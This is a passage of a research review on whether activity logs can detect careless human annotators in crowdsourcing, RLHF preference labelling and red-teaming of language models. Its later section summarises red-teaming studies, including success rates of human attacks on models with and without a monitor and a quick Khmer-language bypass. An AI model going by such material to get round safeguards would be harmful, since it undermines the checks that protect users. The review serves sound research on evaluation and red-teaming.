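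In *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018), Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues used existing expert labels and compared logs with other evidence more directly. They collected 3,984 judgments from 106 Mechanical Turk workers on whether web pages were relevant to given search topics. About 66% of the judgments matched those of experts from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search engines.

Their models used timing and counts of clicks, scrolls, mouse movements, key presses, pastes and window changes. The best model for predicting whether a label was right was a random forest that used counts of short event sequences, such as a click followed by a scroll. The researchers compared the log models with each worker's track record, estimated from the expert-checked judgments in the training data. This record serves the same purpose as past results on gold questions.

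| Method | Accuracy when test workers could also be in the training data | Accuracy for new workers |
|---|---|---|
| Assume every label is right | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Worker's record | 69.6% | Not available |
| Decision tree, similar to Rzeszotarski and Kittur's | 61.5% | 60.4% |
| Random forest using event sequences | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Event sequences and worker's record | 70.3% | Not available |

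Adding logs to the worker's record raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 28 of the 3,984 judgments. For new workers, who had no record, using the logs was 3.2 points more accurate than assuming that every label was right, a gain of roughly 130 judgments. The older kind of decision tree was less accurate than that assumption, despite its good results on nouns.

Goyal and colleagues also tried to predict each worker's recent accuracy, measured over their last five judgments. The event sequences and the worker's record predicted it about equally well, and combining them did no better than using the sequences alone. But five judgments are too few to measure accuracy reliably. Even if every worker were right exactly 66% of the time, scores out of five would vary with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The models' typical error was about 22 points, so chance probably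 accounts for most of it.

The researchers then used the logs to combine labels, giving more weight to judgments that looked reliable and leaving out the least reliable. At the best cut-off, 72.0% of the combined labels were right, compared with 66.7% for the Dawid and Skene method and 64.9% for a majority vote.

This comparison favors the log model, so it is limited evidence that logs are better than labels alone. The log model learned from expert judgments, which the other two methods did not use, and its reported result is for the cut-off that worked best. Dawid and Skene's method also had few overlapping labels to use, because 1,170 of the 2,294 pages and topics had only one label. A better test would give the methods the same expert judgments and at least three labels for every page.

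Goyal and colleagues used label quality predicted from logs to decide when to ask another worker about the same page. This saved some money because it needed 9% fewer labels than using all of them, and the results were slightly more accurate (67.4% compared with 66.2%).

### Careless dataset annotation

A research group in Japan has published more recent studies, starting with surveys on smartphones. Gogami (2021), in *Inappropriate response detection based on smartphone screen operation in online survey*, logged 5,692 people and reported a detection rate of 85.9%, compared with 55.6% in earlier work on a similar task. Scrolling features were especially useful, but they may be less useful in annotation if the whole text fits on one screen.

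Fukumitsu (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Response Quality Deterioration for Annotation Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, tried to detect careless work while people were still annotating. The 56 students and 90 crowd workers in the analysis marked the names of places, buildings, vehicles and routes in 24 short Japanese texts about travel. The features included time, clicks, cursor speed, text selections and the number of labels a person added.

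Fukumitsu called an annotation careless if its F1 score was below 0.7. F1 combines precision, the share of the person's labels that are right, with recall, the share of the correct labels that the person found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An annotator who finds two of the four names in a text and makes no other mistakes has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. This annotation would count as careless in the study, even if the annotator had read the text closely and misunderstood the instructions. By this standard, 43% of the crowd workers' annotations were careless, even when Fukumitsu accepted labels that covered only part of a name. Most of these workers were probably still trying, so the detector is better described as predicting poor annotations.

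The model did this with 74.4% accuracy on crowd workers it had not seen before, compared with 56.8% for labeling every annotation good. It found 60% of the poor annotations and wrongly flagged 15% of the good ones. About three quarters of the annotations it flagged were poor. At the same error rates, that share would fall to about 18% if only 5% of all annotations were poor.

The number of labels was by far the most important feature. Accuracy fell to 72.5% without the label counts, so the rest of the log contains some information about quality. But Fukumitsu didn't test a model with only the label counts, so it is unclear how much cursor movements and clicks add to the information already in the finished annotation.

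In the student data, poor annotations had more clicks, text selections and cursor movement per label. Fukumitsu suggests that these annotators were hesitating or losing concentration. Missing labels may explain part of the difference, because they spread the same activity over fewer labels. Careful people also hesitate over hard tasks.

Fukumitsu also compared each crowd worker's behaviour with their behaviour on a practice text, to allow for people who always work quickly or move the mouse a lot. This raised accuracy from 73.2% to 74.4%. The gain is small, but one practice text gives only a rough idea of someone's normal behaviour.

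Taira, Matsuda and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Response Quality Degradation During Crowdsourced Annotation Tasks*, relied more on each person's history. People judged on their smartphones whether image captions were correct, while an app recorded how they held the phone and touched the screen. The researchers trained a model on a person's earlier work and tested it on that person's later work. It identified poor responses with a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.73.

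This design suits tired annotators, whose behaviour changes during a session, better than people who make no effort from the start. It also needs checked answers from each person before it can make predictions. The F1 score is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how common poor responses are. If half of the responses were poor, a detector that flagged every response would score 0.67.

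### What logs add to labels

One way to measure the value of a log is to add it to a model that already uses agreement between workers. Venanzi, Guiver and Kohli (2016) did this with the time taken on each task. Their model, BCCTime, estimates the true labels, each worker's reliability and how long each task should take. On two public datasets in which workers linked names in a text to the right person or thing, BCCTime was up to 11% more accurate than existing methods.

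This result is better evidence for timing data than most crowd-work studies provide, because the model uses time and labels together. But 11% is the best result, not the average. The tasks also had right answers, so the model could learn which response times went with mistakes. Preference labels have no right answers to learn from unless the developer adds gold questions or treats the majority's preference as correct.

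Logs are probably most useful when a worker is new. If a worker is right 66% of the time, an estimate of their accuracy from five gold questions has a standard error of about 21 percentage points. After 100 gold questions, the standard error is about 5 points, so a log that predicts quality as weakly as those in Goyal and colleagues' study would add little. Developers could therefore use logs to decide whose early work to check, then rely more on the results of those checks.

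Logs could also help where agreement is misleading, for instance when several people copy the same source. A worker who submits labels two seconds after opening a long task has probably not read it, even if the labels match everyone else's. The quality scores in these studies would count that person as a good worker, so they can't show how well a log detects copying. To test that, researchers would need to know how people produced their answers, perhaps by asking some of them to copy. Rzeszotarski and Kittur tried something similar by asking half the image taggers to cheat without getting caught. Many of those asked to cheat produced acceptable work anyway, and the researchers had to combine the two groups.

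## What logs reveal about preference labelling

An annotator who compares two answers leaves few of the signals that tutoring detectors depend on.

| Signal in a tutor | Counterpart in preference labelling |
|---|---|
| Time per step | Time per pair, or per word if the interface tracks reading. Much of it is reading time. |
| Wrong attempts | None. The annotator clicks once, and nothing marks the click right or wrong. |
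| Hint requests | None. Asking a chatbot is the closest equivalent, and the log may show only a change of window. |
| Repeated answers | Runs of choices on the same side of the screen. |
| Estimated skill | None in the log itself. Repeated pairs and clear-cut pairs could partly replace it. |

Runs of choices for the same side are easy to interpret if the software puts the two answers in random order. A careful annotator then has an even chance of choosing either side, so their runs should average two choices. The probability that a careful annotator chooses the same side for ten pairs in a row is 1 in 512, but if 300 careful annotators each judge ten pairs, there is a 44% chance that at least one of them will do so.

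### Replacing the right answer

In preference labelling logs, a quick choice looks the same whether or not the annotator read anything, whereas in tutoring software a quick right answer means something different from a quick wrong one. Annotators also get no instant feedback, so they leave no run of retries to detect. Carelessness therefore shows up, if at all, only over many pairs.

The slip model uses a student's next two answers to decide whether an error was careless. Developers could build a rough substitute from clear-cut pairs, on which nearly all careful readers agree. Suppose 95% of careful annotators prefer answer B, 10% of choices are careless, and careless choices are made at random. If an annotator picks A, the probability that the choice was careless is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%, which leaves a 47% chance that the annotator read both answers and preferred A.

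Showing the same pair again later, with the sides swapped, would help separate these explanations. If careful annotators never change their minds, the probability that the original choice was careless rises to 95% if the person now picks B and falls to 10% if they pick A again. People do change their minds, so the real probabilities would be less extreme. Clear-cut pairs are better for this test than close ones because people probably waver less on them. The annotator must also have forgotten the pair, or the repeat only tests memory.

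*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeating items to test whether a label reflects a preference at all. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses preference labels.) The paper draws on Philip Converse's 1964 research on public opinion, in which many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

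An annotator can be inconsistent without being careless. Someone with no settled view on a delicate moral question may read two replies to it and choose differently a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is more likely with questions about values than with clear differences in quality. They suggest looking for widely varying ratings of content that gives no basis for a preference, such as a routine greeting.

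An annotator can also be consistent for the wrong reason. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeat, and so will someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "easy to act on". Repeats are therefore best at finding occasional lapses and poor at finding people who game the task with a fixed rule.

### Tracking how people read

The mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on how annotators read. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of answers from the "helpful" part of a dataset that Anthropic made public in 2022. They left out pairs in which both answers had fewer than three words, as well as the longest tenth of the items. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words in total. Three of the study's 300 Prolific workers judged each pair.

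Agreement between annotators was low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two annotators, was 0.25. If the two answers were chosen equally often overall, this means two annotators agreed on about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Annotators matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time.

Participants often stopped reading before the end of an answer. On average, they held the cursor on 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of the words in the prompt for long enough to count as reading. Even careful readers are unlikely to reach 100%, because people barely pause on words such as "a" and "the". But the skipped words were concentrated near the ends of answers, and participants skipped more of the answer they rejected. De Langis and colleagues suggest that readers often recognise the worse answer early and stop.

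The researchers then compared annotators who agreed about a pair with those who disagreed.

| Measure | Agreed | Disagreed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | 0.006 |
| Moves between the prompt and answers | 2.42 | 2.56 | 0.001 |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Overlap in the words they focused on | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The overlap result was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. The difference in reading speed was significant, but people who disagreed read more slowly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fast readers were careless. This is probably because close pairs take longer and also divide opinion.

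The difference is also very small. Three annotators on each of 1,000 items make about 3,000 pairs of annotators. If the test used all of them, its result (t = 2.73) corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. A detector that used reading speed alone to predict disagreement would have an AUC of about 0.53. The test treats the pairs as independent, although the same people appear in many of them, so the p-values may be too small.

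De Langis and colleagues counted a section as re-read if the person came back to it after visiting another, ignoring visits shorter than a second. People re-read something in 54% of trials, and this was more common among annotators who agreed. But going back and forth between the two answers, which happened in 18% of trials, was more common among those who disagreed.

The difference may come from why people went back. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned last to the answer they then chose, which looks like a final check, while looping looks more like indecision. A detector that only counted returns would not distinguish between them.

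Several features of the study limit what it can show about carelessness:

- The roughly 57 trials that the researchers dropped because people read under 10% of the words probably included some of the most careless work.
- Every participant was a native English speaker with an approval rating of at least 95% on Prolific, so the sample may have contained few careless people.
- Revealing text with a mouse may change how people read. In a pilot survey with 68 responses, 20 people mentioned the mouse tracking. Seven of them disliked it because it slowed them down, while some of the eight who liked it said it helped them focus.
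- Agreement is not correctness. Two people who stop after the opening lines may agree because both missed the same error at the end.

The lack of a link between words read and agreement is weak evidence that skimming is harmless. The same result could occur if competent people skim when a choice is easy, or if skimmers make the same mistakes as each other.

De Langis and colleagues suggest that developers could flag abnormally fast reading as possible low-quality work, and repeated re-reading as possible low confidence. They did not test either flag, and their averages give little support for them, since the annotators who agreed read faster and re-read more often. An extreme cut-off might still work, because reading ten times faster than everyone else is not comparable to reading 7% faster.

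### Fast choices as strong preferences

Some researchers treat a fast choice as a sign that the annotator strongly prefers one answer, rather than as a sign of carelessness. This would be useful because the choice alone doesn't show whether the annotator found that answer slightly better or far better.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. It describes a person who gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a barrier on one side or the other. The gap r is how much better answer A is than answer B. The barrier a is how much evidence the person wants before choosing. Then

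P(choosing A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

mean decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r

When the answers are equally good, the mean decision time is a². The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Without the times, the choice formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a different scale.

The table gives some results, with time in the model's own units.

| Gap (r) | Barrier (a) | Chance of choosing the better answer | Mean decision time |
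|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% (equally good) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4.3 | 1 | 99.98% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |

In the rows with a barrier of 1, people almost always make the same choice once the gap reaches 2, so their choices reveal little about how much larger the gap is. Decision times keep falling as the gap grows, so they could provide that information.

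The mean time of 0.23 in the last row could come from a careful annotator with a very strong preference or from a hasty one with a moderate preference, who picks the worse answer 27% of the time. As the barrier approaches zero, the modelled annotator's choices become immediate and random. Carelessness and strong preference both speed up responses, so only the choices distinguish them.

Sawarni and colleagues fix the barrier at 1 for most of their analysis and show how to adapt the method when the barrier is unknown. They also assume that everyone has the same underlying preferences once the model accounts for known differences. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) let preferences differ between people but assume that everyone has the same barrier. They aim to estimate the average strength of preference in a group, even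 if each anonymous person makes only one choice.

The estimator gives faster choices more weight. With a barrier of 1, a choice at time 0.5 gets a weight of about 1, while a choice at 0.2 gets 4 and one at 0.1 gets 9. This weighting is right if everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. If some people are careless, the method gives their hasty clicks the most influence.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on choices between rewards received at different times. It worked better than using choices alone, but those tasks involve much less reading than comparing chatbot answers. The time taken to label a preference includes reading, which the simplest diffusion models leave out. Sawarni and colleagues treat reading time separately and note that it may depend on the text.

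Results on real preference labels have been less encouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged pairs of model answers, with four judgments per pair. Their method ranks each annotator's choices by speed, comparing only choices between texts of similar length, and trains a reward model to score the two answers further apart when the choice was faster. In simulations where quick choices did indicate strong preferences, the method matched an ordinary reward model with 61–83% of the data.

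A reward model trained on MultiPref with response times scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick good answers, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training. When random rankings replaced the times, the model scored 47.7%, so the real times were no more useful than random rankings. The method can work, because the model scored 55.6% when Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among the four annotators to indicate the strength of a preference.

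For a typical annotator, response time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators, which helps explain the failure. People were slightly faster on pairs with more agreement. When the researchers also grouped the texts by length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05. MultiPref annotators had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, and the recorded time covers all of that work, so a simpler task might give a clearer signal.

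One result could be a sign of careless annotation. When Kaufmann and colleagues compared response times across all annotators without adjusting for each person's pace, the reward model did worse on MultiPref's own test data than one trained on random rankings. They suggest that consistently fast annotators may have produced poor labels, which the method then treated as strong preferences. Alternatively, they say, the method may have treated choices about long texts as weak because the texts took longer to read.

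### Two annotators with the same average time

Adjusting response times for length and difficulty could make them more informative. In an invented example, two annotators, Ana and Ben, judge the same four pairs. The usual time for each pair is the median time other annotators took on it.

| Pair | Usual time | Ana | Ben | Ana / usual | Ben / usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 words, clear-cut | 30 s | 21 s | 47 s | 0.70 | 1.57 |
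| 120 words, close | 45 s | 32 s | 50 s | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 400 words, clear-cut | 80 s | 56 s | 48 s | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 400 words, close | 125 s | 87 s | 51 s | 0.70 | 0.41 |

Two annotators, Ana and Ben, both average 49 seconds per pair, so a check on average time can't tell them apart. A minimum of 25 seconds would flag only Ana. She takes about 70% of the usual time for each pair and slows down for long texts and close choices, as you would expect from a fast reader. Ben takes about 50 seconds whatever he is shown, so he may be waiting for a plausible amount of time before clicking.

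With many more pairs, a developer could estimate how each person responds to length and difficulty using a model such as

ln(time) = person's pace + b × ln(words) + c × closeness + random variation

where b and c differ between annotators. Ana's values would be close to everyone else's, while Ben's would be near zero. A low value of b or c is more suspicious than a fast pace, because people have different reading speeds but nearly everyone who reads the whole text needs longer for 400 words than for 120.

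This comparison doesn't prove that Ana is careful, because she would have the same times if she always read only the first 70% of each answer. De Langis and colleagues recommend comprehension questions about the later parts of answers to encourage people to finish reading them. These questions would also test whether Ana reads to the end. Pairs in which one answer is clearly worse because of an error near its end would test the same thing without an extra question.

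Choices on ordinary clear-cut pairs would help separate a strong preference from a low barrier. In the diffusion model, someone with a barrier of 1 gets about 2% of pairs with a gap of 2 wrong. Someone with a barrier of 0.25 decides about eight times faster and gets 27% wrong. Over 20 such pairs, the careful person would probably get none or one wrong, and the hasty person about five. These pairs are a kind of gold question, though, so most of the evidence comes from the answers rather than the log.

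Ben may also have an innocent explanation. He might allow himself a fixed time per pair, or the log might include time he spent reading the guidelines on short tasks. Four pairs are too few to judge him.

### What makes annotators disagree

Adjusting for difficulty requires a measure of how closely matched the two responses in each pair are. Disagreement among other annotators is an obvious candidate, but it may depend on how the question was asked.

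Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from the same Anthropic dataset in two formats. In one, the students rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer or said that neither was better. The same two students judged each item in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

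Pairs of students agreed at similar rates in the two formats. They gave the same response 59% of the time when choosing between answers, and 54% of the time when the researchers worked out preferences from separate ratings. Students' own preferences matched across the two formats only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, and reversals made up 12% of the total.

Only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement in the two formats was 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that disagreement depends more on the format and the choice of annotators.

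This is a reasonable reading, but carelessness could produce part of the same pattern. If a student lost concentration on different items each time, their disagreements with a colleague would also fall on different items. No students repeated the task in the same format, so the study can't separate the effect of format from ordinary lapses. Two judgments per item are also too few to measure ambiguity well, which by itself would lower the correlation.

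To adjust response times for how closely matched the two answers are, a developer needs several judgments of each pair in the format being checked. Even three may not be enough, because three careful people choosing independently on an evenly balanced pair will all agree a quarter of the time, making the pair look clear-cut. Extra judgments cost money, and many preference datasets have only one per pair. The developer could instead use the gap between the scores a reward model predicts for the two answers, but it would be least reliable on unfamiliar kinds of answer, where human labels matter most.

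### Changes within a person

Comparing annotators with their own earlier work avoids some of these problems, but it may miss changes in judgment that don't affect speed.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a framework for finding such changes. They call a sustained change in an annotator's attention, mood or self-control a "rater state shift". Suppose unaffected annotators prefer answer A with probability p₀, a fraction f of labels come from people in a changed state, and that state changes the probability by δ. The overall probability is then

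p = p₀ + fδ

If annotators give 20% of labels in a changed state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these labels would score A 0.12 higher than the other answer, when the two should have the same score. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the error.

This formula can also describe ordinary tiredness. If rested annotators choose A 90% of the time and tired ones choose at random, δ is −0.4. With 20% tired labels, the overall share choosing A falls to 82%. Such tiredness pulls preferences towards an even split. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are more concerned about states that favour one kind of answer. They suggest, for instance, that people under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance.

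The proposed audit uses data that a log is likely to contain: session length, gaps between judgments, the recent share of distressing prompts, and when the instructions changed. An auditor would check whether an annotator's choices drift with these measures after adjusting for topic, model version and rubric. If the drift disappears after those adjustments, the conditions being measured are less likely to explain it.

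The framework is a hypothesis, and its numbers are illustrative. The evidence for psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence of such a shift among preference annotators. But if everyone on a project is under the same strain, a detector that compares annotators with their colleagues will miss it, just as it would miss gaming if most of them did it.

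The closest data on change over time come from a simpler task. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three university students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, using software that recorded the time of each label. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

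Speed did not explain the decline in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the largest change came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply after speed had levelled off. The students also took about as long over tweets on which they agreed as over those on which they disagreed.

Runs of the same label looked more promising. Their average length rose from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of inattentive labelling. However, the mix of labels also affects run length. With the dataset's final proportions of positive, negative and neutral tweets, random order alone would give an average of about 1.6. If positive tweets fell to 5% and the rest were split almost evenly between negative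 and neutral, the average would be about 1.8. A detector should therefore compare run lengths with those expected by chance from the mix of labels.

The strongest predictor was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labels came within a minute and 0.65 when they were spread over more than a day. The researchers attribute the wider spread in later batches to academic deadlines. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students were comparing answers, which the platform's log would not record. Early batches had both shorter gaps and higher agreement, so the gap may partly reflect the stage of the project.

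### No validated detector

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have validated a log-based detector of careless preference labelling. Companies may have private ones. The available studies relate reading or response times to agreement, use time to estimate preference strength, or propose tests that nobody has yet run on preference annotators.

Simple filters remain common in related work. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of commonsense judgments about how long things last, accepted only crowd workers with approval rates above 95% and required at least 5 seconds per task. It then estimated each worker's competence from agreement with others and repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring worker until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6. This procedure guarantees high agreement in the remaining data, so the agreement isn't evidence that the removed workers were careless.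 It could remove many people for honest disagreement if applied to preferences, where alpha was 0.25 in the mouse-tracking study.

To validate a detector, researchers could randomly assign some annotators to read only one answer before choosing and others to read both. People told to skip an answer may behave differently from people who are careless on their own, so researchers would also need to check the detector on paid work, using pairs in which one answer is clearly better and questions about the last part of each answer.

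The test would have to use annotators' normal interface. A detector trained on blurred text could use the time spent on each word, the share of words read and the order in which people read the answers. On an ordinary page that shows both answers in full, it would have little more than total time, scrolling and the final click.

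## What logs reveal about red-teaming work

Red teaming leaves a much fuller log than preference labelling, where a single click may be the only action. Red teamers also see immediately whether an attempt failed, so they try again, which produces runs of attempts like those in tutoring software logs. But good work has no typical pattern in the log. A skilled tester may stop for ten minutes to think, or send thirty versions of one idea, and still not find a successful attack.

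### Success is a poor guide to effort

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed logs from Crucible, a free website that challenges people to break the security of language models. Its software verifies each success. Of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users, 1.97% succeeded, but the rate ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest. About 41% of users never solved a challenge.

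Success also depends on the model under attack. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers paid 127 remote workers to attempt ten attack tasks each. Workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against a version trained to resist such attacks, and 7.1% against that version with a monitor checking its replies. Among equally able workers, about 1% would finish with no successes if they faced only GPT-5-Mini, compared with 48% if they faced only the monitored version.

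Attempt counts are an unreliable measure of effort. Workers made an average of 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained version, which the researchers interpret as greater effort. But people presumably stop once they succeed, so a harder target would raise the count even if nobody tried harder.

Quick successes are also hard to interpret. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA (2026), describes a red-teaming challenge in which an attack took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. A detector that treated very short sessions as careless would penalise the person who found the more serious weakness.

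### What published datasets show about the workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents in unusual detail an early project at Anthropic in which 324 American crowdworkers produced 38,961 conversations. Workers described their plan before each conversation, chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn, and rated their own success from 0 to 4 afterward. The 307 workers from Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and the 17 from Upwork, a freelancing website, earned $20 an hour.

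About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the conversations, averaging around 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. A detector would therefore have plenty of data on a few workers and very little on most. One prolific worker's bad habit could also affect more of the dataset than the carelessness of many occasional workers.

Some workers reused a sentence template, filling its two blanks with different words each time. Ganguli and colleagues blame this on paying workers per set of conversations, which rewarded them for finishing more sets.

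About 35% of attacks were successful by the workers' own ratings. When three other people rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement among all four raters was low, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Inflated self-ratings could explain the last increase, but kappa doesn't show who gave the higher ratings. Attackers also know what they were trying to achieve, which may lead them to judge the result differently.

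A later Google project, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues' *STAR* (2024), paid workers for their time so that they had no incentive to rush. Its 225 red teamers produced 8,360 conversations averaging 16.4 turns, whereas most of Anthropic's had one to four. Google suggested 10 to 15 turns and Anthropic asked for four, so we can't conclude from the difference in length that Google's workers tried harder.

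Other projects range from small expert teams to public contests. *Render Before Reading* (2026) hired seven specialists, while Gray Swan (2025), a security company, ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute.

| Source | People | Work recorded | Payment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 crowdworkers | 38,961 conversations | Mostly $7.50–9.50 per five conversations | About 35% of conversations, by self-rating |
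| *IH-Challenge* | 127 remote workers | 804 tasks | Base pay plus shared bounties | 7–36% of tasks, depending on the target |
| *Render Before Reading* | 7 experts | 2,894 submissions in 144 hours | About $20,000 in total | 13% of submissions |
| Gray Swan | Public contest | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 in prizes | 3.4% of attempts |

The success rates are not comparable because a task in one project could include dozens of attempts, while a conversation in another could be a single exchange. The experts cost about $139 an hour and made a submission roughly every three minutes.

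### Possible signs of low effort

A developer could look for several kinds of low effort, but each measure has an innocent explanation.

| Possible low effort | Measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying prompts | Long pastes with little typing; matches with public collections | The worker drafted the text in another program |
| Filling in a template | Similarity between attempts | The worker is refining one idea |
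| Ignoring replies | Time between turns, compared with the length of the reply | The reply was an obvious refusal |
| Stopping at the first success | Time left and attempts made afterwards | The brief asks for one success per task |
| Exaggerating success | Gap between the worker's ratings and other people's | The worker knows more about the subject |
| Repeating an easy kind of attack | Spread across harm topics | The worker has relevant expertise or is avoiding distressing topics |

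As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether any of these measures identifies careless red teamers. The field is still developing basic methods. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) proposed a workshop whose aims included scenario libraries and ways to calibrate automated red teaming.

Similarity is the easiest measure to calculate. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), a study of automated red teaming, uses a diversity score based on word overlap between prompts. For two prompts of equal length with no repeated words, a simple version is:

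similarity = shared words / words in one prompt

diversity = 1 − average similarity over all pairs

Suppose a worker has to find geography questions that a model gets wrong, and sends these five:

| Prompt | Words shared with A | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|
| A. What is the capital city of France today? | – | – |
| B. What is the capital city of Spain today? | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| C. What is the capital city of Bolivia today? | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
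| D. Tell me where the French government is based. | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| E. How many rivers cross the border of Chad? | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |

The average similarity over all ten pairs is 0.425, so the diversity score is 0.575. But B and C are equally similar to A, although C is a much better test because Bolivia's constitutional capital is Sucre, while its government sits in La Paz. D and E also have equal scores, although D asks for the same fact as A and E is a new question. A worker could therefore raise the score by having a chatbot reword one prompt fifty times.

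Researchers can instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings would probably place A and D close together, but they might also place B and C close together. To tell refinement from repetition, a reviewer would need to see whether each change responded to the model's last reply.

### Thinking and repetition

Good testers pause to think and reuse approaches. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans who had studied at regional universities to spend 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express prejudice against graduates of such universities. They averaged only 4.1 attempts, each taking between 1 and 26 turns. One participant, who reported spending a lot of time thinking, made eight attempts, five of which used the same basic approach with different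 characters and settings.

Most participants also kept the researchers' example prompts open in another browser window, so a detector that counted window changes could mistake this for asking a chatbot. Pasting is similarly ambiguous, because workers may draft prompts elsewhere, which can also make their work look unusually fast. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that people who review the work of OpenAI's contractors look for very fast work. Their instructions call AI-detection tools unreliable and tell them to judge the overall pattern.

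Mulla and colleagues built the closest thing to a log-based detector of red-teaming behaviour, although it detects automation, not carelessness. They began with simple rules, such as labelling a session automated if it had more than 40 messages in a minute. They then trained a classifier on features that included the number of messages, the regularity of their timing and the share that were repeats. Finally, they used two language models to review the sessions that the classifier flagged. In total, they labelled 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated.

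Message count was the classifier's most important feature, but this is partly circular because the rules that supplied most of its training labels also used message counts. The two language models disagreed considerably, with one flagging 580 sessions and the other 881. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably mislabelled some people who worked at a regular pace.

Their results suggest that repetition should not be treated as laziness, since a detector that flagged regular, repetitive messages would have flagged many of the most successful users. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. People who can write a script may be better testers anyway, so automation may not explain the whole gap.

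Manual sessions contained what the researchers call "thinking periods", when users studied a reply before trying again. The researchers started a new session after any gap of more than five minutes, so someone who thought for six minutes would be counted as having two shorter sessions. This cutoff was reasonable for finding scripts, but it would be a poor way to measure persistence.

### The effect of the brief

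The range of harm topics workers cover depends heavily on their instructions. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples from several datasets into 20 themes. They assigned rules and demographic groups to their own workers to improve coverage, and they report less clustering than in earlier projects. Yet the three largest themes contained 56% of their conversations, compared with 52% of Anthropic's. Google's workers mostly covered gender, race and medicine because their instructions focused on those topics. A worker's narrow range is therefore informative only when compared with that of others given the same instructions.

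The instructions given to red-teamers also affect how often their attacks succeed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, with time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then had one language model carry out 22,500 attacks under different instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. The attacker and its settings stayed the same, so differences in effort can't explain these results. Human workers may respond differently, but developers should still account for differences in instructions before comparing workers.

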